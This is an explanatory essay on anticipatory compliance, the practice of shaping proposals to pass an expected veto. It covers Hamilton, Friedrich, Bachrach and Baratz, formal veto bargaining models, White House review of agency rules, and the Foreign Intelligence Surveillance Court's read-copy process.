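# Anticipatory compliance: how proposals are shaped to pass a reviewer, and what this does to checks and balances

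## What anticipatory compliance is and where the idea comes from

Anticipatory compliance is the practice of changing a proposal before submitting it so that the expected reviewer will approve it. Agencies, legislatures, companies and grant applicants all do it. Suppose an environmental agency wants to cut the legal limit for a solvent in drinking water from 50 micrograms per litre to 5. It cannot issue the rule until an office under the president approves it, and its staff are fairly sure that the office will send back anything stricter than 20. They propose 20, and the office approves the rule without comment. The public file contains one proposal and one approval, and does not mention the limit of 5 that the agency wanted.

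The agency is the proposer, the body that drafts a decision and needs approval for it. The office is the reviewer, which can approve the proposal or refuse it. A veto is any formal refusal by a reviewer, so a returned rule, a denied application and a law struck down by a court all count. The status quo is whatever stays in force after a refusal, here the old limit of 50. The staff preferred 5 to 20, but they gave way because they believed the office would refuse 5, and a refusal would have left people drinking water at 50.

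Governments build approval steps like this one because of an old principle, the separation of powers. In the broad sense, it means dividing authority among bodies that judge independently, so that each can stop the others' errors or abuses. James Madison, defending the draft US Constitution, called the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny." In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) distinguishes several principles that the phrase combines. One is that different institutions should make laws, judge and administer. Another is that no one person or body should hold too much power, whatever the power is for. A further principle, checks and balances, is that one body's actions ordinarily need another's agreement, which gives the second body a veto. The solvent case concerns checks and balances. Waldron's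 strict separation of functions is not at stake, because the agency and the office both belong to the executive.

### Hamilton's silent veto

The idea that a veto can have an effect without being used goes back at least to March 1788. The draft Constitution let the president return a bill to Congress, which could then pass it only with a two-thirds vote in each house. In *The Federalist 73*, Hamilton gave this power two purposes. It lets presidents defend their office against a legislature inclined to absorb it, and it helps guard against laws passed through haste, faction or bad intent. The veto can serve the second purpose even if the president is no wiser than Congress. Hamilton argued that the more often people examine a measure, and the more their situations differ, the fewer errors get through, because one bad motive is unlikely to affect every part of a government at once.

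Critics had called the veto useless because a president would hardly dare to use it. Hamilton partly agreed that presidents would be reluctant. Even the British king, who had far more influence than any president would have, had not refused a bill for a very long time. (Hamilton said the king preferred to "strangle a measure" on its way to the throne, which he could do privately, without Parliament having to guess what he would refuse.) But Hamilton answered that a rarely used veto would still be available for clear cases, and that it would also have a silent effect. Legislators who know that someone they cannot control may block them will often hold back from what they would otherwise rush into, out of "the bare apprehension of opposition."

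The legislators who hold back in this passage are men "engaged in unjustifiable pursuits," but a legislator with a good bill and an unfriendly president has the same reason to trim it or drop it. Hamilton did reply to the general worry about losing good laws. He argued that stopping a few of them is justified if a number of bad ones are stopped too, but this relies on a strong preference for keeping the law as it is. He also gave no actual example of silent restraint. His evidence from experience was New York's council of revision, in which the governor sat with the state's senior judges. The council had used its veto freely and often with success, and had won over some of its fiercest opponents. That record supports a veto in frequent, visible use, but Hamilton's case for the silent effect rested only on his reasoning about legislators' motives.

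### Friedrich's rule

Carl Friedrich gave the idea its name in political science in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). To explain why influence is so hard to observe, he argued that people under someone's influence anticipate that person's reaction and act accordingly, so their conduct changes with no outward sign of a change.

Friedrich's example is a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. Someone asked Crowe in private how much public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one time it had forced the Foreign Office to change course, in a dispute over Venezuela. This implied that the public had very little influence. Friedrich thought Crowe was wrong to count only reversals. Officials discussed almost every day how the public or Parliament would react to their moves, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had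 to reverse themselves. Crowe overlooked this influence even though he worked inside the institution, so other insiders' accounts may miss it too.

Friedrich concluded from this that if a person or group has forced even one visible reversal of a decision, their influence probably runs through the whole setting. This is his rule of anticipated reactions. The looser version, that people act on the response they expect from those with power over them, is the reasoning behind the rule. The rule itself is about what counts as evidence of influence, and it requires at least one reversal. If a reviewer has never refused anything, Friedrich's wording gives no grounds for inferring whether it has influence. He presented the rule as a hypothesis and supported it with illustrations.

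Friedrich thought that anticipating a reviewer's reaction could do harm even when the prediction was correct. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, held back from announcing that Britain would fight beside France and Russia because he believed that the cabinet would then have to resign. Friedrich thought Grey had read Parliament and the public correctly, but he called their influence on Grey "of the most fatal sort." Grey's hesitation left Britain's position unclear, and some, including the French statesman Raymond Poincaré, counted it among the major causes of the war.

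### The second face of power

Around 1960, American social scientists were arguing about who ran American cities. Sociologists tended to find that a small elite did, while political scientists tended to find that power was widely spread. Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), came from the political scientists' side. Dahl proposed a rough measure of a person's influence, which was to count how often they pushed a policy through against opposition, vetoed someone else's policy, or started one that nobody opposed.

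Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that such a test detects only power exercised in open decisions. The second face of power is the ability to keep a matter from coming up for decision. Their most useful example is in a footnote. Dahl had concluded that a New Haven citizens' commission was virtually powerless because it had neither initiated nor vetoed any of Mayor Richard Lee's proposals. But Dahl had also remarked on Lee's skill at estimating what the commission would support or reject. Bachrach and Baratz argued that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose.

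They showed only that counting the commission's vetoes could not settle whether it was powerful, which is a much safer claim than saying that it was. *Two Faces of Power* adds that people who dominate in this way may not know it, because nobody has seriously challenged them. A reviewer could therefore shape every proposal it receives and honestly believe that it never interferes.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), by the same two authors, connects their argument to Friedrich's rule and applies it in the other direction. Suppose a president sends Congress only bills that most members will like, and Congress enacts all of them. An observer can't infer from this record that the president has power over Congress, since the president may be the one giving way. The paper also names a corollary, misanticipated reactions, in which someone grudgingly conforms to what they think another person wants,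 then discovers that they misread the other's wishes or that no penalty was coming. The solvent agency could be in this position, since the office might have passed 5.

By Bachrach and Baratz's definition, one party has power over another only if the two want different things and the second gives way for fear of losing something it values more than what it gives up. If the first party has to impose the penalty, its attempt to use power has failed, because the threat alone should have been enough. On this view, a veto happens when anticipation fails. They also noted that threats repeatedly made but never carried out gradually lose their force, so proposers may stop adjusting to a reviewer who warns but never refuses.

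The second face of power is a broader idea than anticipatory compliance. One of the 1963 examples comes from a small town that two sociologists had studied under the name Springdale. School administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated, that laymen held the leading posts and that the town decided everything by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet and proposed nothing. Anticipatory compliance usually does produce a proposal, but without the parts on which the proposer expected to lose. An agency that shelves a planned rule because it thinks no version worth having would pass is a borderline case.

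### Where the term stops

The solvent case counts as anticipatory compliance because the staff expected a refusal and so, before filing, gave up the version they preferred. Without that expectation, the same behaviour may mean something else. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a soldier who halts at an armed sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries, and who would have stopped even without the gun. If the agency's staff had read the office's earlier reasoning on solvents and come to think that 20 was the right number, they would be like that soldier, because they would have changed their minds rather than been deterred.

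Obeying a known rule is also different from anticipatory compliance. If a statute forbids limits below 20, an agency that proposes 20 is following the law, and its choice can be explained without considering how a reviewer might react. In *Against Anticipatory Obedience* (2025), the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) draws this distinction for universities under political pressure. It accepts that universities may have to comply with legislation and court orders, but holds that no institution should "go further than the law demands." The two categories overlap when the law is vague. Legislators who draft a bill to survive a constitutional challenge are obeying the constitution and also guessing how judges will read it, and they rely more on guessing when the text is less definite.

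In open negotiation, each side states a position and then moves. If the agency had filed 5 and the office had answered with 30 before they settled on 20, the limit would be the same, but anyone reading the file could see what each had wanted. Anticipatory compliance and negotiation overlap in pre-filing review, where a reviewer comments informally on a draft before the proposer formally submits it. An agency that weakens its draft after a telephone call from the office is still changing a proposal before submission to win approval, but it is also bargaining, or at least receiving an offer. The agency no longer has to guess what the office will accept, and the public file looks the same as if there had been no call.

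Anticipatory compliance differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry, through deliberate action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. In anticipatory compliance, the reviewer need not intend or do anything, and the proposal may move toward the public interest or away from it. The two can occur together. If solvent manufacturers have won over the president's office, and the agency weakens the limit in its rule to suit that office, the manufacturers benefit without having captured the agency.

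Most readers will have met the phrase "obedience in advance." The historian Timothy Snyder, in *On Tyranny* (2017), argues that most of the power of authoritarianism is freely given, because people think ahead about what a more repressive government will want and offer it unasked. His central example is Austria in 1938. After the chancellor gave in to Hitler's threats, local Nazis forced Jews to scrub the streets, and Austrians who were not Nazis looked on with amusement or joined in stealing Jewish property. Snyder writes that the Nazi leadership learned from this what it could get away with, and in August Adolf Eichmann set up the Central Office for Jewish Emigration in Vienna.

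Those Austrians were adjusting their own conduct, not a proposal, and they faced no reviewer with a defined power to approve or refuse. Snyder also argues that each act of compliance is "teaching power what it can do," so the demands grow. The solvent case mostly lacks this feedback, because a ruler can learn from a concession only by seeing it, and the president's office never hears about the 5. Snyder's evidence includes historical episodes, which illustrate the pattern but cannot show how events would have gone without it. He also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most subjects followed instructions to give what they believed were severe electric shocks. That result is evidence about obedience to orders, and much less about obedience before any order arrives.

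Still, Snyder's pattern and anticipatory compliance overlap wherever a government that people fear also has formal power to approve their work. The AAUP applied Snyder's idea to universities that act "to comply in advance of any pressure to do so," and universities depend on governments for money and permissions. In early 2025, a US government list of undesirable words became public. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) found that economists at universities relying heavily on the National Science Foundation, a federal funder of research, then sharply reduced their use of the listed words in sensitive contexts. The drop was largest for material on gender, race and the environment, and the paper attributes it to career incentives. A researcher who removes such a word from a grant application is adjusting a proposal to suit a reviewer, which becomes the broader behavior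 Snyder warns about when the researcher removes the word from everything they write.

The solvent agency has done nothing so alarming. It made an ordinary calculation under a review that exists to stop its mistakes. Hamilton might have counted the absence of the stricter limit of 5 as a silent effect of the veto. Someone who drinks the water could answer that the office never examined that limit, never had to give a reason against it, and may not have opposed it. They would disagree about whether the check is working or being lost when a proposer adjusts in silence.

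## How a proposer works out what will pass

The solvent agency's staff settled on 20 micrograms by asking whether the president's office would prefer their rule to the old limit of 50. Political scientists have a model of this reasoning that began with school budgets. In many US states, a school board drafts a budget, and the district's residents vote for or against it but cannot amend it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) asked how much a board could get if it wanted as large a budget as possible. They showed that if nobody else can make a proposal, a board can often get more than the median voter's preferred level, which the usual theory said majority rule would produce. This is because voters can only choose between the board's budget and what they would get by refusing it.

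### The take-it-or-leave-it model

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) presents the model with a single reviewer. Policies lie along a line, which might measure spending or the strictness of a rule. The status quo is at *q*, the reviewer's ideal policy is at *p* and the proposer's is at *c*. Each side cares only about how far the final policy is from its own ideal. The proposer makes one offer, and if the reviewer refuses it, the policy stays at *q*. Both sides know all three points.

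The proposer reasons backwards from the reviewer's decision. The reviewer will approve any policy that is at least as close to its ideal, *p*, as the status quo *q*. These policies form the acceptance set. If *q* is below *p*, the set runs from *q* to 2*p* − *q*, which is as far above *p* as *q* is below it. The reviewer is indifferent at the two ends, and the model assumes that it approves there. The proposer offers the point in the set nearest to *c*.

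Suppose the status quo is 0 and the proposer wants 1. A reviewer whose ideal is 0.25 accepts anything up to 0.5, so the proposer offers 0.5, which is approved. A reviewer whose ideal is 0.6 accepts anything up to 1.2, so the proposer offers 1, which is also approved. The first reviewer's power to veto halves the change, even though the reviewer never uses it. In the solvent case, an office that accepts limits between 50 and 20 must have an ideal halfway between them, at 35.

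The reviewer at 1/4 gains little from this, because 1/2 is exactly as far from its ideal as the old policy of 0. The veto has protected it from a policy of 1, which it would have disliked much more, but the proposer takes all the benefit of the change. Real reviewers may reject a proposal that leaves them no better off. In the ultimatum game, a common lab experiment, one player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second refuses. Cameron and McCarty note that people sometimes refuse stingy offers that they should accept according to the theory, and that proposers are more generous than it predicts. They knew of little or no experimental work on veto games themselves, but a proposer who expects a reviewer to resent a bare minimum has a reason to stop short of the edge of the acceptance set.

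The worse the status quo is for the reviewer, the more power the proposer has. If the old solvent limit had been 65 instead of 50, an office with an ideal of 35 would have accepted anything down to 5, and the agency would have got the rule it wanted. Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing this in Oregon, where a school district needed its voters' approval for any budget above a legal maximum based on its spending in 1916. For many districts that maximum was zero. They predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low maximum would end up with larger budgets, because their voters would be choosing between the board's figure and almost no schooling. Most voters can therefore be better off if the board may raise some tax without their approval.

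A reviewer can also use a veto only to hold a proposer back, not to push it further. If the reviewer wants 0.6 and the proposer wants only 0.3, the proposer offers 0.3 and the reviewer accepts, because refusing would return the outcome to 0.

### What a count of vetoes shows

With the status quo at 0 and a proposer who wants 1, the model gives these outcomes for four different reviewers:

| Reviewer's ideal | Acceptance set | What the proposer does | Vetoes |
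|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.2 to 0 | Proposes nothing | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | Proposes 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | Proposes 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 1.2 | Proposes 1 | 0 |

Without a reviewer, the policy would be 1 every time. The veto prevents the whole change in the top row and none of it in the bottom row, yet the reviewer never refuses a proposal in any row. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the power a veto gives cannot be inferred from how often it is used. Bachrach and Baratz had made a similar point about the New Haven commission, but they could only say that its record was consistent with two explanations. The model shows how one set of rules produces the same record of no vetoes at every level of reviewer influence.

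An unused veto doesn't show that a reviewer is strong, because the reviewer in the bottom row never refuses either. Telling the rows apart requires knowing something about what the proposer wanted. The result also assumes that the proposer never guesses wrong, but real reviewers do sometimes refuse.

### When the proposer has to guess

Suppose the proposer does not know which reviewer it faces. With probability π the reviewer is strict, with an ideal of 1/4, and otherwise it is lenient, with an ideal of 0.6. Both would approve an offer of 1/2, but that leaves the proposer 1/2 short of what it wants. If the proposer offers 1 instead, the lenient reviewer approves and the proposer gets everything it wants, while the strict one refuses and leaves the proposer 1 short. The average shortfall from offering 1 is therefore π, so the proposer takes the risk if π is at most 1/2.

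Vetoes now happen when the proposer gambles that the reviewer isn't strict and is wrong, though the gamble may have been sensible. The number of vetoes is still a poor guide to the reviewer's power. As π, the probability that the reviewer is strict, rises from 0 to 1/2, vetoes become more common. Once π passes 1/2, the proposer switches to the safe offer and vetoes stop, even though the reviewer is now more likely to be strict.

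Vetoes should also be more common when the proposer and reviewer probably want very different things. A proposer who wanted 2 would propose 1.2, the most that the lenient reviewer accepts, and would risk a veto until π reached about 0.58. A proposer who wanted less than 1/2 would face no risk, because both reviewers would approve its ideal.

These figures are for a proposer that minds a shortfall of 1 twice as much as a shortfall of 1/2. A more cautious proposer that minds it four times as much would offer 1 only when π is below 1/4. If π is 0.3, it offers 1/2, although the reviewer would have approved 1 seven times in ten. Bachrach and Baratz called such cases misanticipated reactions. The proposer never finds out about them, because either reviewer would approve 1/2.

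### Seeming stricter than one is

The lenient reviewer would approve 1 but much prefers 1/2, which is 0.1 from its ideal, while 1 is 0.4 away. It would therefore like the proposer to think it is strict. Claiming to be strict would not work, because if the proposer believed such claims, every lenient reviewer would make them, and they would carry no information.

*Veto Threats* (Matthews 1989) works out how much a reviewer can still convey when it can say anything without penalty. Suppose the example has a third possible reviewer, an easy one with an ideal of 0.9, and the chances are 40% strict, 30% lenient and 30% easy. If nobody speaks, the proposer offers 1 and the reviewer refuses 40% of the time. If the reviewer speaks first, an easy one has no reason to threaten a veto, because it prefers 1 to 1/2, so it says it will accept the proposer's ideal. The other two threaten a veto. A proposer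 who hears the threat knows that the reviewer isn't easy, which raises the chance that it is strict to about 57%. The proposer therefore offers 1/2, which both the strict and the lenient reviewer approve.

The lenient reviewer was bluffing, and the bluff worked because a strict reviewer would have made the same threat. The proposer also gains, because its average shortfall falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and its proposals are no longer refused. Matthews proved that such talk can produce at most two different proposals, the proposer's favourite and a compromise. Oddly, in *Veto Threats* reviewers only ever refuse the compromise. Anyone who would refuse the favourite has already made a threat and is offered the compromise instead, which some of them are too strict to accept. There is also always an equilibrium in which the proposer ignores whatever the reviewer says.

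In a rival theory by Ingberman and Yao, a threat is a public promise that would hurt the reviewer to break. Suppose everyone knows that the reviewer's ideal is 0.6. The reviewer would normally accept 1, because that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. But suppose it pledges to refuse anything above 0.6, and breaking the pledge would hurt it at least as much as keeping the status quo would. It then does better to refuse any higher offer, so the proposer has to offer 0.6. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) compared the two theories on 443 US bills from 1945 to 1992, and Matthews's theory fitted the record better.

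A reviewer can also build a reputation by refusing a proposal, which is a greater sacrifice than talk because the old policy stays in force. If two separate proposals will come up in turn, a lenient reviewer may refuse the first, even if it is better than the status quo for the reviewer, so that the proposer thinks the reviewer is strict and softens the second. McCarty showed in earlier work that a proposer who expects this may make the first offer generous enough to remove the temptation to refuse. Presidents whose views are far from those of Congress should then get their best terms early in office, while they still have a reputation to build, and worse terms later.

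### More than one offer

In the basic model, a refusal ends the process, but real proposers can often submit a revised version. If both sides know each other's ideals, the chance to revise doesn't change the offer. The reviewer at 1/4 might refuse 1/2 in the hope of getting 0.4, but the proposer would face the same choice in the next round and offer 1/2 again. Primo proved that this holds for almost any number of rounds and any degree of patience, in a result that Cameron and McCarty summarise.

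Extra rounds do matter when the proposer is unsure. In the example of the strict and lenient reviewers, imagine that the proposer can make one more offer after a refusal unless the process breaks down, which happens with probability ρ. The proposer would like to ask for 1 and fall back to 1/2 if refused. For that to work, the lenient reviewer has to accept 1 straight away. Accepting leaves the outcome 0.4 from its ideal. Refusing leaves the outcome 0.1 away if the second offer comes and 0.6 away if the process breaks down, which averages 0.1 + 0.5ρ. The lenient reviewer therefore accepts only if ρ is at least 0.6.

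If breakdown is that likely, only a strict reviewer refuses, so a refusal shows the proposer that the reviewer is strict, and it comes back with 1/2. A second chance makes the proposer bolder. At ρ = 0.6 it opens with 1 if π is at most 0.625, compared with 0.5 when it had only one offer. If breakdown is less likely, the lenient reviewer would do better to refuse an offer of 1, even though it prefers that offer to the status quo, and wait for a better one. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. Important bills usually return after a veto and minor ones often don't, so if this account is right, presidents will veto important bills more often.

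*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies patient players who can keep bargaining indefinitely, and finds two possible patterns. The proposer may start high and concede so quickly that the reviewer gets close to its own ideal. Or it may "leapfrog", which means starting low and demanding more after a veto. In the running example, it would first offer just under 0.2, say 0.19. The strict reviewer accepts, because 0.19 is close to 1/4 and the next offer will be worse. The lenient reviewer refuses, because 0.19 is slightly further from its ideal than 1 is. The proposer then knows the reviewer is lenient, so it offers 1 and has no reason to concede. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner think bargaining norms may decide which pattern occurs, so a proposer cannot work out how much to concede from the number of rounds alone.

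### Offering a menu

The proposer could also offer both 0.19 and 1 and let the reviewer choose. The strict reviewer picks 0.19 and the lenient one picks 1. This is better for the proposer than offering only 1, because it gets a little from the strict reviewer instead of nothing.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, looked for the best menu for a proposer to offer when the reviewer's ideal could be anywhere in a range. If ideals near the status quo are more likely than ideals near the proposer's, the best menu contains everything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. A reviewer whose ideal is on the menu chooses it. If ideals near the proposer's are more likely, a proposer that isn't risk-averse does best to offer only its own ideal. Legislatures write something like a menu when they authorise spending up to a ceiling and let the executive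 choose the amount.

With the full menu, a reviewer whose ideal is 1/4 gets 1/4. If the proposer had known that ideal, it would have offered 1/2 and left the reviewer no better off than before. A reviewer can therefore lose a lot when a proposer learns exactly what the reviewer wants, even though that knowledge also prevents vetoes.

### Persuading the reviewer first

So far the proposer has taken the acceptance set as given and fitted the proposal to it. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who can try to change the set. Neither side knows which policy would suit the reviewer best, and the proposer can commission a study to find out more. Suppose the reviewer's best policy is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the status quo is 0, and doubling a policy's distance from what is best for either side more than doubles that side's loss. The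 reviewer's best policy is 0 on average, so without further information the reviewer rejects any proposal above 0.

The proposer's best study reports only whether the reviewer's ideal is above −1/3. Two times in three, the answer is yes. The reviewer's ideal is then 1/3 on average, so the reviewer will accept anything up to 2/3, and the proposer offers 2/3. The study works partly because it omits the reviewer's exact position. If it had included that, every reviewer with an ideal between −1/3 and 1/3 would have refused the offer. When the answer is no, the reviewer keeps the status quo, and no change would have suited both sides anyway.

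Kim and colleagues found that if the reviewer's dislike of a miss grows with the square of its size, the best choice is always either a yes-or-no test of this kind or no study at all. Persuasion helps most when the two sides start far apart. The proposer must also commit to the study in advance and report the result honestly, because the reviewer would not believe a proposer who could bury an unwelcome answer.

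### What the model leaves out

The model represents a proposal only as a position on a line. A limit of 20 backed by years of toxicology is the same point as a limit of 20 drafted in an afternoon, so the model leaves out proposers who win approval by doing better work, or who stop trying because they expect to lose. It also assumes that the reviewer can tell where a proposal lies on the line. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) drop that assumption in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* and find that a reviewer who may be unable to judge a proposal often rejects proposals that would have benefited both sides.

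Many proposals have to satisfy several reviewers. If any one of them can block a proposal, it has to be acceptable to all of them. A US president can veto a bill, but two-thirds of each house can override the veto, so Congress can satisfy either the president or the legislators whose votes would complete an override. Majority votes are harder still to predict. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that needs two of three voters to approve a new bridge. As the condition of the old bridge improves from very bad to good, the voter whose limit decides the budget changes four times. A proposer in that position has to work out whose approval matters before working out what that person will accept.

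The model also assumes that a proposer wants its proposal to pass. Groseclose and McCarty described "blame game" vetoes, in which Congress sends the president a popular bill it knows the president will veto, so that voters see the president as extreme. This is the reverse of anticipatory compliance, because the proposer uses its prediction of the reviewer's reaction to get a refusal.

In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour reasoned that if observers already regarded a veto as certain when Congress passed the bill, uncertainty about the president could not have caused it. According to Cameron and McCarty, he found that news coverage had predicted most vetoes, though not all. That counts against misjudgement as the main cause of presidential vetoes. It doesn't prove that most were staged, because a proposer with a second chance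 may open with an offer it thinks will probably be refused, as with the offer of 1 in the haggling example. Staging a veto also requires an audience, and most vetoes are too obscure for voters to notice, as Cameron (2012) points out in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*. He thinks that vetoes aimed at an audience happen but are rather special events.

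## How proposers learn a reviewer's wishes before they file

In the last section's examples, the proposer knew the probability that its reviewer was strict. Real officials and companies have to estimate this themselves. They can study past refusals, especially if the reviewer gave reasons, and listen for public threats, such as a president's promise to veto a bill. Some reviewers publish guidance on the kinds of proposal that are likely to fail. Proposers can also call the reviewer's staff to ask about a particular case, or get the reviewer's comments on a draft, which are close to a decision.

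The more precise sources of information about a reviewer's wishes tend to be less public. Anyone can read a published refusal, but a proposer with a different proposal has to guess how it applies. Comments on a draft address the proposal itself, but often only the proposer and the reviewer see them. The public record may therefore contain the least about the best-informed proposers.

### Draft rules at the White House

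The office in the solvent example has a real counterpart, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which is part of the president's budget office. Congress created it in 1980 to reduce paperwork. The next year President Reagan ordered most agencies to send it all their draft rules, which came to between 2,000 and 3,000 a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011), a second order in 1985 made agencies list their planned rules annually, so OIRA could stop or change a rule before much work had been done on it. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 replaced both orders in 1993. It limited review to significant rules, such as those likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, and the number of reviews fell to between 500 and 700 a year.

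Under the 1993 order, an agency submits a significant rule to OIRA twice, once before proposing it to the public and once before making it final. An OIRA desk officer checks the draft against the law, the president's priorities and the order's principles, such as weighing costs against benefits, and usually discusses it with the agency by phone or email. OIRA generally has 90 days to clear the draft, with or without changes, or to return it with a written explanation. The agency can also withdraw it. OIRA's staff say they don't approve or disapprove rules, because Congress gave that authority to the agencies. But an agency that can't settle a disagreement with OIRA has to take it to the president.

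For some rules, the agency shows OIRA a draft before filing it. OIRA explained in 2001 that an agency's position may have hardened by the time it files, so early comments are more likely to change it. The take-it-or-leave-it model leaves out this effect because the proposer's preferences in it are fixed. Showing a draft early also lets the agency explain a complicated rule before the 90-day review period starts. OIRA had about 55 staff, too few to do this for every rule, so it concentrated on those with legal deadlines or large effects.

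In *Rulemaking* (2003), GAO, Congress's audit office, tried to measure OIRA's effect on rules. It examined 85 rules that nine health, safety and environmental agencies had changed or withdrawn during review, or that OIRA had returned, in the year to June 2002. GAO concluded that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them, 17 by suggesting changes, seven by returning them and one by asking the agency to withdraw it. At OIRA's suggestion, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed manganese from a list of hazardous constituents of waste. The sample left out rules that passed review unchanged. Of all 102 rules the nine agencies submitted that year, OIRA significantly affected about a quarter.

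GAO could count only documented changes. It noted that in a 1996 study, Department of Transportation officials had said they would not even propose certain provisions because they knew OIRA would not accept them. This is the same kind of anticipatory compliance that the solvent agency practised, and GAO's count of 25 would not include it.

### Why the return letters stopped

John Graham became OIRA's administrator in July 2001 and wanted the office to act as a "gatekeeper." Under Clinton, OIRA had seen itself more as a counsellor to the agencies, and it returned only seven rules from 1994 to 2000. It returned 18 in 2001, all after Graham arrived and 11 of them in September. OIRA published its return letters, which usually criticised the agency's economic analysis. Graham called the letters the stick in a "carrot and stick" strategy, and in early 2002 he said that agencies were "rolling the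 dice" if they waited until the last minute to consult OIRA.

From July 2001 to February 2002, OIRA returned 21 of the 415 rules it reviewed, or about 5%, but over the next 15 months it returned only two of 863. OIRA said that agencies were sending it better work and, more importantly, that agency staff were talking to OIRA staff earlier to prevent late returns. GAO reported this explanation without testing it.

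The timing suggests that agencies had learned from the letters, but returns may have fallen for other reasons. Graham was also enforcing the 90-day limit, which his predecessors had often let reviews exceed. Reviews that overran fell from 149 in 2001 to nine in 2002, and OIRA sent at least two of the return letters shortly after a rule's 90 days had ended. Some of the 2001 returns may therefore have come from clearing a backlog, and those would have ended whether or not agencies learned anything. Agencies may also have withdrawn rules that OIRA would otherwise have returned, since neither side had to explain a withdrawal. OIRA may instead have become less strict, but agency officials told GAO that it was demanding more thorough economic analysis than it had a few years earlier.

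The fall came so quickly that I think agencies were more likely fixing rules late than anticipating OIRA's objections from the start. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that 16 rules from 2006 to 2008 had taken about four years each on average, though with a wide range. If rules took anything like as long in 2002, agencies had started most of the ones OIRA saw that year before Graham took office, and could not have designed them around his preferences. In a few months, they could still redo the economic analysis, or show OIRA a draft and fix whatever its staff disliked, which is roughly what OIRA described. But OIRA had an interest in describing its strategy as a success, and GAO's evidence that informal reviews had increased came mostly from OIRA's own statements.

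Agencies had not learned to write drafts that OIRA would leave unchanged. GAO followed 12 rules through OIRA's review for the 2009 study, and 10 changed during it, five of them in the regulatory text itself. In one, the Food and Drug Administration cut the time for which companies had to keep samples of dietary supplements from three years to two. None of the 12 rules received a final refusal, but they are too few to represent all agencies.

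An agency's knowledge of its reviewer can also go out of date. Department of Transportation officials were sure in 1996 of what OIRA would reject, yet the department received eight of the 23 returns in 2001 and 2002, more than any other department. A former OIRA administrator told GAO that each administration's OIRA is a reaction to the one before. If the department was still relying on what it knew in 1996, it was anticipating the objections of the previous administration's OIRA.

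### What the public file on a rule contains

Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to tell the public what substantive changes they make during OIRA's review and which of them OIRA suggested. OIRA maintained that this requirement covered only formal review, though it also said its influence could be greatest before formal review began. In late October 2001, the EPA informally gave OIRA a draft rule on penalties for heavy diesel engines that missed emission standards. The EPA formally submitted the rule on 10 December, and OIRA finished its review ten days later. The formal review of one EPA water rule, to which OIRA made significant changes, lasted a single day.

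Even the records of formal review were incomplete. GAO found that agencies had clearly identified the changes OIRA suggested in about 62% of the rules for which they were required to do so. The workplace safety agency said it kept such material out of its public file so that it would not become part of the official record in a lawsuit. OIRA's database marked a rule as changed even if the agency had only corrected its own wording. Graham extended disclosure to informal review only for meetings with outsiders. The public could therefore learn that a company had met with OIRA about an unfiled draft, but not what changes OIRA then asked the agency to make.

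GAO recommended that agencies document OIRA's substantive changes regardless of when they occurred. Graham refused, arguing that officials need to explore options without working "in a fishbowl." GAO replied that it had seen no chilling effect where agencies already disclosed such changes. However, the agencies that disclose voluntarily may be the ones with the least to hide. GAO eventually closed this recommendation as not implemented, along with six of the other seven it had made.

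### Surveillance applications

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence. It works largely in secret, and normally hears only from the government. Press reports often mention that it approves more than 99% of applications. The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), explained the high approval rate in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

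Justice Department lawyers first send the court a "read copy," a nearly final application without the required signatures of senior officials. In most cases, they must do so at least seven days before they want a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff examines it, often telephones the department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government may add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. The annual statistics that the attorney general sends to Congress include only final applications, so they omit read copies that the government drops.

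The court keeps its lawyers' analyses and its judges' notes so that the next judge can consult them if the government asks for a renewal. The court therefore has a good record of its objections, while the public has a count of approvals. For 2000, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, compiled by the privacy group EPIC, lists 1,012 approvals, one modified order and no denials.

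In the summer of 2013, the court began counting changes itself. From July to September, 24.4% of the matters submitted to it changed substantively because of its questions or actions. Walton thought those three months were typical. The figure includes cases in which the government only supplied more information, so it doesn't measure how often the court narrowed the surveillance. Walton also admitted that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgement call.

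The count also begins only when the read copy arrives. Department lawyers who speak to the court's staff every day must have a fair idea of what a judge will question, and the 24.4% excludes anything they left out for that reason. The figure therefore measures how often they guessed wrong or chose to test the court. It could rise because judges became more demanding or because lawyers prepared applications less carefully.

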